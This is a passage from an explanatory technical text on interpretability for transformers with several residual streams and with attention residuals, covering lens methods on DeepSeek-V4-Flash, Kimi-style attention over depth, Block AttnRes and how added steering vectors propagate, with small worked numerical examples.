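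### Lenses for several streams

A lens needs one vector to decode, and a model like V4 has four. Let h be the row of weights with which the model combines the streams before the unembedding. If we hold all coefficients fixed, a vector δ added to stream s after sublayer l contributes cₛδ directly to the final vector, where cₛ is entry s of

c = h H_res(L) … H_res(l+1)

and L is the last sublayer. The direct path still delivers the added vector, multiplied by a number that we can calculate. With h = (0.9, 0.1) and one toy mixing step, c is (0.7, 0.3).

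The R-lens, the repaired version of the Jacobian lens, takes this approach with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. It treats the residual-mixing coefficients as constants when passing derivatives back through the network, along with the normalisation divisors and the routing weights of the experts. V4-Flash was the largest model tested, and the one on which the R-lens improved most on the Jacobian lens. The comparison shows that a lens can give useful results on a model with four streams, but not how much freezing the mixing coefficients contributed, because the R-lens freezes the other quantities too.

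The logit lens can also decode each stream separately. In one experimenter's trial on another 781-million-parameter mHC model, three of the four streams gave the same top word at the last layer. In a related model that computed H_res differently, the streams gave different words. Both results come from a single prompt, but they suggest that one stream's decoded word can be an unreliable indicator of the model's prediction.

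### Attention residuals

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Residuals*, a paper from the team behind the Kimi models, replace the running sum with a form of attention over depth. The model keeps a list for each token, with the embedding as s₀ and the output of sublayer i as sᵢ. Each sublayer has its own learned query vector q, and reads

h = Σᵢ αᵢsᵢ, with αᵢ = exp(q · RMSNorm(sᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(q · RMSNorm(sⱼ))

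The weights αᵢ add up to 1. The sublayer normalises h, computes its output, and appends that output to the list instead of adding it to a stream.

When the query is zero, every stored output has the same weight, so h is the running sum divided by the number of outputs. Normalisation removes the divisor, so the sublayer receives exactly the same input as it would in a pre-norm model. *Multi-Head Attention Residuals* (Luo, Cai and Hu, 2026) reports that training starts with queries of zero, so the model effectively begins as a pre-norm transformer and learns to depart from it.

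For a toy neuron with the query (0, 1), the weights are 0.29 on the embedding (3, 1) and 0.71 on the head's output (1, 3), and before normalisation h is (1.58, 2.42). Adding (4, 0) to the stored head output changes it to (5, 3). This turns the head's output away from the query and lowers its weight to 0.57, so h shifts by (2.56, −0.28), whereas with fixed weights it would shift by (2.84, 0). The second coordinate of h falls, although the edit changed only the first coordinate of the head's output, because more weight now goes to the embedding, whose second coordinate is smaller.

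An edit to one stored output reaches every later sublayer directly, but each sublayer weights that output differently. One may give it almost no weight and a much later one may give it a lot, so the edit can seem to vanish and then return. Scaling up the output without changing its direction changes the size of what the sublayer reads, but not the output's weight. There is also no stream at layer 20 to steer, so adding a vector to what a sublayer there reads affects only that sublayer directly, and later sublayers only through its output. To make a vector persist, a researcher has to add it to a stored output.

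Storing every output takes a lot of memory, so large models use a compromise, Block AttnRes. Raschka explains in *Attention Residuals* that outputs add up in the ordinary way within a block of sublayers, and the model stores only one sum per block. Each block therefore has its own short residual stream, and a vector added to it stays there. Later blocks can give more or less weight to the block's sum, but they cannot separate one sublayer's output from it.

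The best-known released model with attention residuals is Moonshot's Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. *Kimi K3* (2026) names them as one of the model's two main mechanisms. K3's weights came out on 27 July 2026, and K3.1 Pro's on 4 November. According to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, the main attention change in K3.1 Pro is a new kind of attention between tokens in 24 of its 93 layers, so the model presumably keeps attention residuals. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports a smaller model with blocks of eight sublayers, or four layers.

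The weights αᵢ alone don't show which earlier layers matter. *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?* (2026) masked groups of stored outputs in Block AttnRes, rescaled the remaining weights, and found that the average weight on a source was a poor predictor of the damage from masking it. The formula leads us to expect this, since a source's effect also depends on its length and on whether the sublayer's weights respond to its direction.

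Attention residuals preserve the shared frame because a read multiplies each stored output, as a whole vector, by a single number. We can rotate all the outputs together if we rotate the queries with them. Luo and colleagues' multi-head version restricts these rotations because it cuts the width into slices, four or eight in its best settings, and gives each slice its own weights over the earlier outputs. A rotation that moves content from one slice to another would change what the model computes, so the architecture gives some meaning to the axes. In a 1-billion-parameter test, the multi-head version had a validation loss of 2.754, against 2.759 for ordinary attention residuals, 2.807 for hyper-connections and 2.894 for a plain pre-norm model. On a second set of training text, ordinary attention residuals did worse than the plain model at that size, while the multi-head version kept its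 advantage.
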